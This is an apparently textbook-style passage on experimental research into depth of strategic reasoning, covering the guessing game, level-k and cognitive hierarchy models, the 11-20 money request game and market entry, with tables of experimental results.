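A school class in Göttingen sent Spektrum a joint entry of 0.0228623 and explained how they had arrived at it. About half the pupils wanted to submit their favourite numbers. One pupil pointed out that nothing above 66 2/3 could win. Another suggested multiplying 33 1/3 by two thirds twice, and others objected that the multiplying could go on for ever. The class couldn't agree on how many other readers would notice this, but one pupil thought the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated.

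Many entrants who worked out that the equilibrium was 0 did not choose it. Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments at random from those in the Spektrum contest that described the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium. Of the 50 people, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1 and 29 chose a higher one, though 19 of the 29 chose a number below 10. The 50 choices averaged 6, well below the winning number of 14.7. Most of these readers therefore expected others to reason less than they did, but underestimated the difference.

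Another 21 entrants first tried the game on other people. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. One ran an online contest with 150 participants. The winning number there was 14.81, and the entrant submitted 14.2 to the magazine.

### Why someone who sees the whole chain should not choose 0

Suppose that a player has worked out that 0 is the only equilibrium, but expects the average to be 25. If thousands of people enter, her own number has almost no effect on the average, so the target is

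2/3 × 25 = 16.7.

When the target is 16.7, a player who picks 0 misses it by 16.7, as much as a level-1 player who picks 33.3. A level-2 player misses by 5.6 and a level-3 player by 1.9. The best choice is 16.7, or 16.3 in a group of 15, where the player's own number affects the average.

Choosing 0 makes sense only if an entrant expects nearly everyone else to choose it too. The number 0 is within one point of the target only if the average is below 1.5. If the people who don't choose 0 average 30, at least 95 percent of entrants must choose 0. The newspaper contests were nowhere near this, and the equilibrium number, 0, missed the target by 13 to 16 points. The level-3 number, 14.8, was never more than 2.2 points away.

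Her choice of 16.7 looks like that of someone between levels 2 and 3. A choice of 0 can also mislead, because some people choose it without considering that others may not. Nagel and colleagues connect this with what psychologists call false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people think as one does.

### Tau for chief executives, 80-year-olds and game theorists

Camerer and colleagues compared groups by estimating tau, the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. For each group, they picked the tau that brought the model's average choice closest to the actual average. For example, with tau at 1, the model predicts an average of 37.9 in a large group. A group of 20 chief executives also averaged 37.9, so the estimate for them is 1.0. The table lists ten of the groups, all with p at two thirds and an equilibrium of 0. The last two columns show the standard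 deviation of the choices, which measures their spread.

| Group | Players | Average | Tau | 90 percent interval for tau | Actual spread | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.8 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Nagel's German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.5 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 0.6–1.7 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
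| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.4–3.5 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.8 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Newspaper entrants | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.8–4.7 | 21.8 | 9.2 |

Camerer and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from each group's own choices and estimating tau for each sample. The intervals are wide for small groups. With only 20 chief executives, chance could easily move their average by four points, or about half a step of tau. The data therefore give no reason to think that chief executives, German students and 80-year-olds (healthy spouses of patients with memory problems) differ in depth of reasoning. But the gap between these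 groups and the portfolio managers or game theorists is too large to be due to chance.

The interval for newspaper entrants is very narrow only because the sample is large, and the model describes their choices badly. With tau at 3, it puts 5 percent of people at level 0 and predicts that everyone else picks a number above 15, but the most common choice was 1. The choices were also almost twice as spread out as the model predicts, because many entrants were near the equilibrium and many others far above it. The same is true of the game theorists, whose most common choice was 0. An average number of steps therefore describes hardly anyone in these two groups. The average describes the Caltech students much better, though they have the same tau as the newspaper entrants.

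Game theorists playing other game theorists have reason to choose low numbers both because they reason well and because they expect their opponents to, so their high tau does not measure ability alone.

### Games in which beliefs about others don't matter

The simplest way to measure ability is to use a game in which players don't need to guess what others think. In a two-person contest with p below 1, the target is always closer to the lower number, so 0 never loses, whatever the opponent chooses. Camerer and colleagues had 24 Caltech students and 24 students at a nearby community college play this version. The Caltech students averaged 21.7 and most often chose 0, while the community college students averaged 54.2 and most often chose 50, a difference that beliefs about the opponent can't justify.

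Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, told 85 undergraduates at New York University that each would play against seven computers choosing random numbers from 0 to 100. The best reply is 31.8, or 33.3 for someone who forgets that her own number counts in the average. Anyone who can reason one step or more should choose one of these, but only 49 percent chose a number between 30 and 37. Some of the others may not have tried very hard, since they had a few minutes and could win $10, but they can't have stopped early because they doubted how well their opponents would reason.

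### Changing the opponent

Agranov and colleagues also had 91 students play against each other in groups of eight, and told 99 others that their seven opponents were economics graduate students with training in such games. The average choice was 35.1 against fellow students and 28.6 against the graduate students. Ten percent of those facing graduate students chose a number below 1, and nobody facing fellow students did. Nagel's intervals would classify about half the players in every version as level 1 or above, so the better opponents mainly led people who were already reasoning to go further.

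In a fourth experiment, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each wrote down eight numbers, one for each possible mix of computers and graduate students among seven opponents. About 43 percent steadily lowered their numbers as graduate students replaced computers, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. Another 44 percent varied their numbers without a pattern and averaged around 45 whoever they faced. Most of the rest gave the same number every time.

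Estimated tau for these 54 students was 0.8 when all their opponents were computers and 1.6 when all were graduate students. This is a larger difference than between the chief executives and the high school students, even though the same people played in both conditions. Those who adjusted also seem to have expected the graduate students to pick numbers well above 0. A player aiming for the target who picks 16.2 against seven graduate students expects them to average about 25.

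The eight rows were on one sheet in order, which may have suggested to students that their numbers ought to fall. Agranov and colleagues reply that nearly half the students gave numbers that didn't follow any order. The order could still have influenced the other half. Better evidence against this influence is that the numbers students chose against all computers and against all graduate students were similar to those of students who had faced only one kind of opponent.

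Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, scanned people's brains while they played guessing games against people and against computers that picked at random. Agranov and colleagues point out that some players chose different numbers against the two kinds of opponent. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was higher in players who reasoned at higher levels and in those with a higher "strategic IQ", a measure based on success in the game. Coricelli and Nagel conclude that the region plays a crucial role in thinking about what others are thinking. The correlation doesn't explain why low-level players reasoned no further. The region could be less active because they can't reason about others' reasoning, or because they see no need to.

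In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students in Edinburgh play in groups of three with p at two thirds. The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, and the average fell mainly because more people chose 0. Those who chose 0 wrote that they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

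Barak and Costa-Gomes found that the change came mainly from the 12 of the 72 students they classed as having the highest strategic ability. These students had chosen 0 in at least one two-player contest, found the best reply when told the other numbers, and made choices that fitted their own predictions of what others would do. The effect of beliefs depends on ability here, since a player needs some ability to act on a belief that her opponent is strong.

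The beliefs were wrong, however, because both models, which were early versions, picked 50. The students who chose 0 still won, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. Winning therefore shows little about whether a player predicted her opponents correctly.

### Changing the reward

If people stop reasoning because it is hard work, they should go further when they have more to gain. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta 2014, published in a journal in 2016) builds a model on this idea. Each step k has a cost c(k), which depends on the player's ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the game's payoffs. A player stops at the first step that isn't worth its cost. She can't check whether later steps would be easier, because she hasn't thought of them yet.

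The number of steps a player takes is the highest level she can play, but she may play at a lower one. Suppose her first five steps take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of effort, and each is worth 5 units to her, so she takes three. If she thinks her opponent's steps take 4, 8 and 16 units, she expects him to take only one, and she plays at level 2. If she thinks he is at least as able as she is, she plays at her limit, level 3. When the value of each step rises to 10, her limit becomes 4. She now expects the weaker opponent to take two steps, and plays at level 3 against him.

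Alaoui and Penta tested this with 120 students in Barcelona. Two players each asked for between 11 and 20 tokens and received what they asked for. A player who asked for exactly one token less than the other got 20 extra tokens, and if both asked for the same amount, each got 10 extra. Each step of reasoning from a starting request of 20 lowers the request by one, down to the equilibrium of 11. In half the versions, the bonus for undercutting by one was 80 tokens instead of 20.

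The researchers also divided the students into two groups, by subject (maths and sciences or humanities) in some sessions and by score (high or low) on a test of logic and strategy in the others. Everyone knew which group their opponent was in. To find out whether players consider what their opponents believe, a third version had a science student play against the number that a humanities student had chosen when facing another humanities student, and the other way round. The table shows the average request.

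| Player | Bonus | Same kind of opponent | Other kind of opponent | Other kind, who was facing its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science or high score | 20 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Science or high score | 80 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | 20 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | 80 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

With the larger bonus, requests fell in all six comparisons, as the model predicts. But requests can also fall without extra reasoning if a player is unsure what her opponent will do. Suppose she thinks he will ask for 20 with a probability of 35 percent, 19 with 45 percent and 18 with 20 percent. With a bonus of 20, asking for 19 brings her 30.5 tokens on average and asking for 18 brings 29. With a bonus of 80, the averages are 51.5 and 56, so she switches to 18 although her beliefs and depth of reasoning are unchanged.

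Alaoui and Penta also apply their model to the traveller's dilemma, a game with the same ambiguity. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim pays a penalty to the other. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt, about 80 percent of players made claims near 300 when the penalty was 5, and about 80 percent made claims near the equilibrium of 180 when the penalty was 180. A larger penalty gives people more reason to think, which would explain the change. But it also lowers the best reply to a random claim from about 290 to 180, so level-1 players would change their claims in much the same way.

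The evidence on opponents is weaker than the evidence on rewards. With the small bonus, science and high-score students asked for slightly more when they faced humanities or low-score students, as they would if they expected those students to reason fewer steps. The difference was 0.4 tokens, significant only at the 10 percent level, and 0.7 tokens in the third version, significant at the 1 percent level. This pattern did not appear with the large bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that the science and high-score students thought the others would reason as well as they did if enough money was at stake. The humanities and low-score students chose about the same whoever they faced.

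The humanities and low-score students also made lower requests than the others in every version. This would mean they reasoned further if each request corresponded to a level, but they may have chosen more erratically, since random requests average 15.5. Asking for 11, the equilibrium, earned the least in nearly every version, and the most profitable requests were 18 and 17, two and three steps from the top.

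## Two-person guessing games

In the two-person contest that the Caltech and community college students played, a player who picks 0 can't lose. The average is halfway between the two numbers and, with p below 1, the target is below the average, so the lower number is always closer. For example, if p is two thirds and the players pick 20 and 60, the target is 26.7, which is 6.7 away from 20 and 33.3 away from 60.

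Zero therefore weakly dominates every other number, and in the level-k model one step of reasoning is enough to reach it. Against an opponent who picks at random between 0 and 100, choosing x wins with probability (100 − x)/100, which is highest at x = 0. Choosing 33.3, the step-1 number in Nagel's chain, wins only two-thirds of the time.

### Choosing more than 0 against one opponent

Brit Grosskopf and Nagel introduced this game to find out why people in larger groups choose numbers above 0. In a large group, someone who doubts that the others will choose 0 has a good reason to avoid it, but with one opponent, such doubts are no reason to avoid 0.

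*Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) describes an experiment in which 132 first-year students in Barcelona played the two-person game without having played any other version. Only 13, or 10 percent, picked 0 in the first round, and 28 picked a number above 50. The prize was small, about the price of a coffee. But *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) reports that even among economists who played the game at research conferences, a large majority did not choose 0.

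Doubts about the other player can't explain these choices. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most people don't look for dominant choices, but start from a number that stands out and respond to it. They also conclude that the high numbers in larger groups come mainly from the players' own limits. This second conclusion is less secure, because a person can miss the fact that the lower of two numbers always wins and still think sensibly about a crowd, where that fact doesn't help. Also, many newspaper readers who described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0 deliberately chose a higher number.

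The rest of the experiment tested whether players came to understand the game. The students played ten rounds with the same partner, and the information they got after each round differed between sessions. By the tenth round, 74 percent of those who saw their partner's number picked 0, compared with 26 percent of those who learned only whether they had won and 25 percent of those who learned nothing. Seeing the partner's number did not always help. In 48 of the 124 cases where players with this information lost, they lowered their number but kept it above the one that had just beaten them.

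The students then played four rounds in a group of 10 to 18. Those who had seen their partners' numbers now chose higher numbers, as people would if they understood the two-person game but doubted the others in a group. However, 36 other students played the two games in the opposite order, and they also raised their numbers at the switch, even though 0 can't lose in the two-person game. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from starting a new game. Only 14 of the 70 students in these two sets of sessions changed between 0 in the two-person game and a higher number in the group, as doubts about others would predict.

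### A multiplier and limits for each player

The two-person game removes the need to think about the opponent, so it cannot measure how far people carry that thinking. *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) introduces two-player games in which the opponent's reasoning does matter. Each player has her own multiplier (0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5), lower limit (100 or 300) and upper limit (500 or 900). Her target is her multiplier times the other player's guess, not times the average of the two guesses. If she enters a number outside her limits, the computer moves it to the nearest limit.

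Each player earns up to 300 points, whatever the other earns. She loses 1.1 points for every unit between her guess and her target up to a distance of 200, and 0.1 points per unit after that. So, unlike in Nagel's game, she has a single best response to any guess she expects. If she thinks her opponent picks at random between his limits, her best response is her multiplier times the midpoint of those limits. Costa-Gomes and Crawford prove that this holds whatever her attitude to risk.

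If Ann's multiplier is a and Bob's is b, Bob's best response to a guess of x by Ann is bx, and Ann's best response to that is abx, as long as no limit gets in the way. If ab is below 1, repeated best responses shrink the guesses until one player reaches a lower limit. If ab is above 1, the guesses grow until one player reaches an upper limit. In equilibrium, that player guesses the limit and the other best-responds to it. If ab is exactly 1, there are many equilibria.

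Suppose that Ann's multiplier is 0.7 and Bob's is 1.5, that both must guess between 100 and 500, and that level 0 guesses 300 on average. The product of the multipliers is 1.05, so the guesses grow. Bob ends up at his upper limit of 500, because his ideal guess, 1.5 × 350 = 525, is above it. Ann's best response is 0.7 × 500 = 350. The table shows the guesses at each level.

| Level | Ann (0.7) | Bob (1.5) |
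|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 210 | 450 |
| 2 | 315 | 315 |
| 3 | 220.5 | 472.5 |
| 4 | 330.8 | 330.8 |
| 5 | 231.5 | 496.1 |
| 6 | 347.3 | 347.3 |
| 7 | 243.1 | 500 |
| 8 | 350 | 364.7 |
| 15 | 295.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 350 | 488.7 |
| 21 | 342.1 | 500 |
| 22 and above | 350 | 500 |

Each player's guess rises by 5 percent for every two levels until it reaches equilibrium, so odd and even levels form separate sequences. Ann's guesses at even levels start at 315 and need to rise by only 11 percent to reach her equilibrium guess, which they do by level 8. Her guesses at odd levels start at 210 and need to rise by 67 percent. Bob's guesses reach his equilibrium guess of 500 at level 7 for odd levels and at level 22 for even levels. Both players make their equilibrium guesses at every level from 22 on.

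An extra step of reasoning can therefore take a player further from equilibrium. Ann's guess is 35 away at level 2 and 129.5 away at level 3. Repeated deletion of dominated choices also solves this game, but it takes 52 rounds because it starts from the limits of 100 and raises the lowest remaining guesses by the same 5 percent every two rounds.

A small change in the multipliers can greatly change the equilibrium. If Bob's multiplier were 1.3, the product would be 0.91, and the equilibrium would be 100 for Ann and 130 for Bob. At level 1, Ann would still guess 210, and Bob's guess would fall only from 450 to 390. Costa-Gomes and Crawford included pairs of games that differ in this way, so that equilibrium players would change their guesses much more than players who reason one or two steps.

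### Sixteen games per person

Eighty-eight students in San Diego each played 16 of these games. They had a new partner in each game and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from others' choices. Their pay was based on five games drawn at random and averaged about 33 dollars, plus a fee for turning up.

For 71 of the students, the limits and multipliers were hidden in boxes on the screen. A student had to click on a box to see its number and close it before opening another, and was not allowed to write anything down. The computer recorded the order in which each student opened the boxes. The other 17 students saw all the numbers throughout, and their guesses did not differ significantly from those of the first group.

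The recordings are useful because each rule requires different information. A level-1 player needs her own multiplier and the other player's two limits, which she averages. A level-2 player also needs the other player's multiplier and her own limits to work out what a level-1 opponent would guess.

Using many different games also lets researchers tell level-k players apart from people who reason by deletion, which they can't do with Nagel's game. With p at two thirds, a player who deletes all numbers above 66.7 and treats the rest as equally likely expects an average of 33.3 and picks 22.2, as a level-2 player does. In the example above, if Ann follows the same rule, she deletes Bob's guesses below 150, expects 325 and guesses 227.5, instead of the 315 she would guess at level 2. The two rules lead to different guesses in 13 of the 16 games.

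Forty-three of the 88 students each matched a single rule to within half a point in at least seven of the 16 games, and three of them matched their rule in all 16. These matches are very unlikely to be accidental, since a student had 200 to 800 whole numbers to choose from in each game.

| Rule | Students with a clear match | Share of their guesses that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 68% |
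| Level 2 | 12 | 72% |
| Level 3 | 3 | 48% |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 54% |

To classify more people, Costa-Gomes and Crawford allowed for errors and considered what information each student had looked up. This let them classify 55 students with some confidence: 29 as level 1, 14 as level 2, one as level 3 and ten as equilibrium. The last best-responded to the guesses the other students actually made. None of the 55 reasoned by deletion. Costa-Gomes and Crawford doubt that any model would describe the other 33 much better than random choice.

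Even the eight apparent equilibrium players may not have worked out the equilibrium by the standard method. They missed the equilibrium guess much more often in games with one multiplier above 1 and one below. In the games where level 3 and equilibrium differ, they departed from equilibrium 44 times, always toward the level-3 guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suggest that these players and the apparent level-3 players combined the level-3 and equilibrium rules.

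The experiment does not settle whether the ordinary level-k model or the cognitive hierarchy model describes the level-2 players. Costa-Gomes and Crawford show that, with these payoffs, a player who expects a mixture of opponents does best by responding to the median opponent. If tau is 1.5, levels 2 and 3 in the cognitive hierarchy model therefore make the same guess as level 2 in the ordinary model.

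The 35 students who matched levels 1 to 3 so precisely must have understood the rules and calculated best responses, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford attribute their departures from equilibrium to their beliefs about the other player. They also trained 148 other students to play against a computer that followed a known rule. Most of these students could find the best guess whichever rule the computer used, including equilibrium. However, they found the equilibrium harder to identify than the level-k guesses, which may partly explain why so few untrained people chose it.

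Grosskopf and Nagel found that 90 percent of students chose dominated numbers in a two-person game with one winner, which seems to conflict with Costa-Gomes and Crawford's finding that 90 percent of guesses in their 16 games were undominated. But dominated guesses were easier to avoid in the 16 games, where random guesses would have been undominated 62 percent of the time, compared with almost never in the game with one winner. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also tested their students on the rules beforehand and sent home those who failed. About a fifth of the recruits for the main sessions left at this stage, a few of them by choice.

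### Whether a person keeps the same level

If level were a personal trait, like height, a researcher could measure it in one game and use it to predict the same person's choices in another. The 43 students with clear matches are the best evidence for this view, because they kept to one rule across games with very different limits and multipliers. Georganas and colleagues also mention some evidence from other kinds of games. In 22 games that Camerer and others studied, a person's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second half.

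Georganas and colleagues ran a more direct test with 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played four undercutting games and six guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. In one undercutting game, players name a number from 1 to 7. A player who names 4 wins 10 dollars from an opponent who names a higher number. Otherwise, a player wins by naming exactly one less than the opponent. Level 1 players name 4, level 2 players name 3, level 3 players name 2, and all higher levels name 1, the equilibrium choice.

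The researchers estimated each student's level in each game. They then compared pairs of games to see how often a student had the same level in both, and whether a student with a higher level than another in one game also had a higher level in the other. They repeated the analysis with Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Undercutting games | Guessing games | Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data |
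|---|---|---|---|
| Same level in both games | 57.6 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Same level expected by chance | 26.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Two students keep their order | 45.3 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Two students swap their order | 13.2 | 19.9 | 14.8 |

In the undercutting games, students' levels were fairly consistent across games, and 39 percent had the same level in all four. In the guessing games, a student's level in one game barely predicted their level in another, and only 6 percent had the same level in all six. Levels were uncorrelated between the two families of games and matched 27 percent of the time, slightly less often than by chance.

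A single guess is a poor measure of a player's level, so people look less consistent than they are. For instance, the method assigns many stray guesses to level 1, because a level-1 player is unsure what her opponent will do and so loses little on average by missing her best guess. When Georganas and colleagues based each estimate on several games, levels became more stable in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, but not in data from their own guessing games.

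They suspect that the instructions explain the difference. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's students had to pass a test on working out their own and their opponent's best responses before they could take part. The Ohio students got shorter instructions and no test, and only 14 percent of their guesses matched a level or the equilibrium exactly. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, exact guesses by the 43 students with clear matches alone made up 32 percent of all guesses.

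Crawford and his co-authors have defended the test on the ground that people outside the laboratory usually understand how their payoffs work. Georganas and colleagues reply that their own instructions explained the payoffs adequately, and that asking people to calculate best responses leads some to use level-k reasoning when they would otherwise have chosen differently. Consistent with this, when they changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that each player had a dominant choice, very few students picked it and the guesses as a whole hardly changed.

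The students took tests of intelligence, memory, reflection and reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and solved a problem about buying a company. Their scores mostly didn't predict their levels either, though students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse on the eye test. Players at higher levels didn't earn more. Level 2 was the most profitable because so many opponents were at level 1.

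In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) used five classes of games to test whether people's depth of reasoning stays the same, and found that it changed both within and between classes. They report in the working-paper version that most people's choices did not fit a fixed depth even in very closely related games. They designed the games to reveal inconsistency without a statistical model, so their result is less affected by the difficulty of measuring a person's level from a single noisy guess.

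A player's level should change from game to game if it reflects what she believes about her opponent, as Liu and Ziegler propose, or how much the next step of reasoning is worth to her, as in Alaoui and Penta's model. The level-k model can still predict individual choices in that case, provided that researchers can say in advance when a level will rise or fall. But Cooper and colleagues could not easily explain the changes they saw by changing beliefs about others, changing incentives, confusion, random choice or low cognitive ability.

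Their own explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. A player who dislikes not knowing how far her opponent reasons may prefer a choice that does fairly well against several kinds of opponent. That choice could match level 1 in one game and level 3 in another, even though she reasons the same way in both.

Changes in individuals' levels may not matter for predicting a crowd's average choice, as long as the share of players at each level stays about the same. Camerer and colleagues found that using one value of tau for many games made their model only slightly less accurate. The shares were also stable in the undercutting games. But in Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the share of students classed as level 0 rose from 1 percent in one game to 43 percent in the next, because many students in the second game guessed in the upper half of the range, which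 no player at level 1 or higher would do.

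## The 11-20 game and market entry: chains that never settle

In most of the guessing games so far, everyone picking the same number is an equilibrium, and each level moves either towards it or away from it. Other games have no equilibrium in which players make fixed choices, or have one only if identical players act differently from each other. In these games the level-k chain goes round in a cycle, however high the levels go, but a group of players at different levels can still produce averages that look like equilibrium.

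### Asking for exactly one less

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game meant to be so simple that a player's choice reveals her level. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. Alaoui and Penta later added a bonus for equal requests, which makes it an equilibrium for both to ask for 11.

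If a player expects a request of 12 or more, her best response is to ask for one less, which pays her at least 31. Nobody can ask for one less than 11, so the best response to 11 is the largest safe amount, 20. If level 0 asks for 20, the requests at successive levels are

20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20, 19, and so on.

Level 9 requests 11, level 10 requests 20 again, and level 23 makes the same request as level 3. If two fixed requests formed an equilibrium, each would be the best response to the other, so the chain would return to its starting request after two steps. It takes ten steps, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed requests.

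The chain is the same if level 0 picks at random. Each number then has a 10 percent chance of being picked, so the bonus is worth 2 shekels on average to anyone who asks for less than 20. Asking for 19 brings 21 on average and asking for 20 brings 20, so level 1 asks for 19. Higher-level players don't need to be certain about their opponents. A player who thinks that more than 52.5 percent of people will ask for 19 should ask for 18, even if she expects the rest to ask for 20.

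### The mixed equilibrium and what students did

The game does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise with the same probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium, every request that a player might make must pay the same on average, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones. The probabilities follow from this:

1. The highest request that anyone makes never wins the bonus, because nobody asks for one more. If it were below 20, a player could do better by asking for 20. So players sometimes ask for 20, and every request they make must pay 20 on average.
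2. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other asks for 20. For this to equal 20, the probability of 20 must be 1/20, or 5 percent.
3. Asking for 18 pays 20 on average if the probability of 19 is 2/20, or 10 percent. In the same way, 18 gets 15 percent, 17 gets 20 percent and 16 gets 25 percent.
4. These add up to 75 percent, and the remaining 25 percent goes to 15. Asking for 14 would then pay 14 + 5 = 19, so nobody does it.

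Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play this game once. Other students played two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because nobody asks for 11 in it. In the costless version, choosing 20 pays 20 and every other number pays 17, plus the usual bonus for being one below the other player, so going below 19 costs nothing more. In equilibrium, each number from 15 to 20 has the same probability q, where 17 + 20q = 20. That makes q 15 percent and leaves 10 percent for 14. The table shows the percentage of players choosing each number.

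| | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, original and cycle versions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Original version, 108 students | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Cycle version, 72 students | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equilibrium, costless version | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Costless version, 53 students | 15 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

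In the original version, 74 percent of students chose 17, 18 or 19, and only 7 percent chose 15 or 16. The equilibrium shares are 45 and 50 percent. Almost everyone who chose 17 to 19 said they had reasoned in steps from 20. Students who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as the result of four steps. Six students noticed that the chain returns to 20.

The most profitable choice against these 108 students was 17, the third step, which earned an average of 23 shekels. Choosing 16, the fourth step, earned 22.4, and choosing 18, 19 or 20 earned between 20 and 20.4. The fourth step would have earned more than the second, 18, but few students took it.

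The cycle version makes 20 a slightly better choice, so more students chose it and many more chose 19. The total share choosing 17 to 19 hardly changed, but choices within that range shifted from 17 to 19. The costless version tested whether people stop because each further step costs them a guaranteed shekel. Its results were close to those of the cycle version, where steps do cost money, so the cost doesn't seem to be what stops people. Comparing the costless version with the original is less clear, because the costless version's rules also draw attention to 20.

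Arad and Rubinstein conclude that students stop at three steps because they don't expect others to take more than two. They suggest that this limit may be related to language, since most people lose track of a sentence with four nested thoughts, such as one about Ann's belief about Bob's belief about her belief about his belief. But they grant that a player can avoid such sentences by working down from 20 one number at a time, remembering only the last number. Wang and colleagues confirmed with a rearranged version of the game that the order in which it presents the numbers also matters a great deal.

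In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who expects a mixture of levels has less reason to keep lowering the request. If tau is 1.5, level 1 asks for 19, levels 2 to 4 ask for 18 and all higher levels ask for 17. The requests settle at 17, but this is not an equilibrium, because if both players ask for 17, either could gain by switching to 16. Arad and Rubinstein estimate tau at 2.36 for the original version. They found no sign in the students' written explanations that they were thinking about mixtures of levels, though a student who mentions only the most common request may still have others in mind.

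These results may not extend far beyond the original game. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) generated 883,320 games by changing features of the 11-20 game such as the range of numbers and the bonus. They had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 games drawn at random from this set. In the average game, language models instructed to reason at various levels gave people's actual choices 1.38 times more probability than the equilibrium did, and 1.48 times more than the cognitive hierarchy model did, so the hierarchy model seems to have had no advantage over equilibrium in these games.

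### Why single best responses cannot produce a mixture

A level-k player expects her opponent to be at level k-1 and plays a best response. If there are no ties, all level-1 players make the same choice, even if level 0 plays randomly. Level-2 players then all make the same best response to that choice, and the same holds at every higher level. If the choices stop changing from one level to the next, they have reached a pure equilibrium, so they never settle in a game whose only equilibria are mixed.

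A level-k chain can leave a mixed equilibrium even if it starts there. Suppose that level 0 in the 11-20 game asks for each amount with its equilibrium probability. A level-1 player then earns 20 on average from any request between 15 and 20, so she has no reason to choose among these requests with the equilibrium probabilities. If she picks each of the six with equal probability, a level-2 player does best by asking for 19, which earns 22.3 on average. Level 3 then asks for 18, and the chain begins to cycle.

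A group of players can match the equilibrium even though none of them randomises. Suppose that 5 percent of people are at level 0, 10 percent at level 1, 15 percent at level 2, 20 percent at level 3, 25 percent at level 4 and 25 percent at level 5. Their requests match the equilibrium probabilities, and nobody could earn more on average by switching. Yet everyone above level 0 is wrong about the others. They all feel certain of winning the bonus, but level-1 players win it 5 percent of the time and level-5 players 25 percent of the time. If everyone moved up to level 5, they would all ask for 15 and nobody would win the bonus.

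The level-k model does not require the shares to come out this way, and in Arad and Rubinstein's data they did not. Camerer and colleagues compared predictions in 22 games with mixed equilibria and found the cognitive hierarchy model more accurate than equilibrium, with a typical error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for equilibrium. In one game that they chose as representative, equilibrium predicts that 67 percent of column players will choose a certain option and the hierarchy model predicts 84 percent. The actual figure was 83 percent. Row players in the same game chose one of their options 28 percent of the time, while equilibrium predicts 67 percent and the hierarchy model predicts 50.

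### Entering a market of limited size

Market entry is the best-known case in which group behaviour comes close to equilibrium even though it isn't obvious how players get there. In Camerer and colleagues' version, many players decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Demand, d, is the fraction of players the market has room for. Each entrant earns 1 if the fraction entering is at most d, and 0 otherwise. Players who stay out always earn 0.5.

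Any outcome in which exactly as many players enter as the market can hold is an equilibrium. An entrant who stayed out would get 0.5 instead of 1, and an outsider who entered would overfill the market and get 0. But players who can't communicate have no way to agree on who enters. The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone enters with the same probability and the number of entrants is close to demand on average.

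Suppose a market has room for 30 percent of players and level-0 players enter half the time. Level-1 players expect too many entrants, so they stay out. Level-2 players expect an empty market, so they enter. Level-3 players expect everyone to enter, so they stay out, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. If the market has room for more than half the players, odd levels enter and even levels stay out. In both cases, if all players reason at the same level above 0, the market is either empty or overfull.

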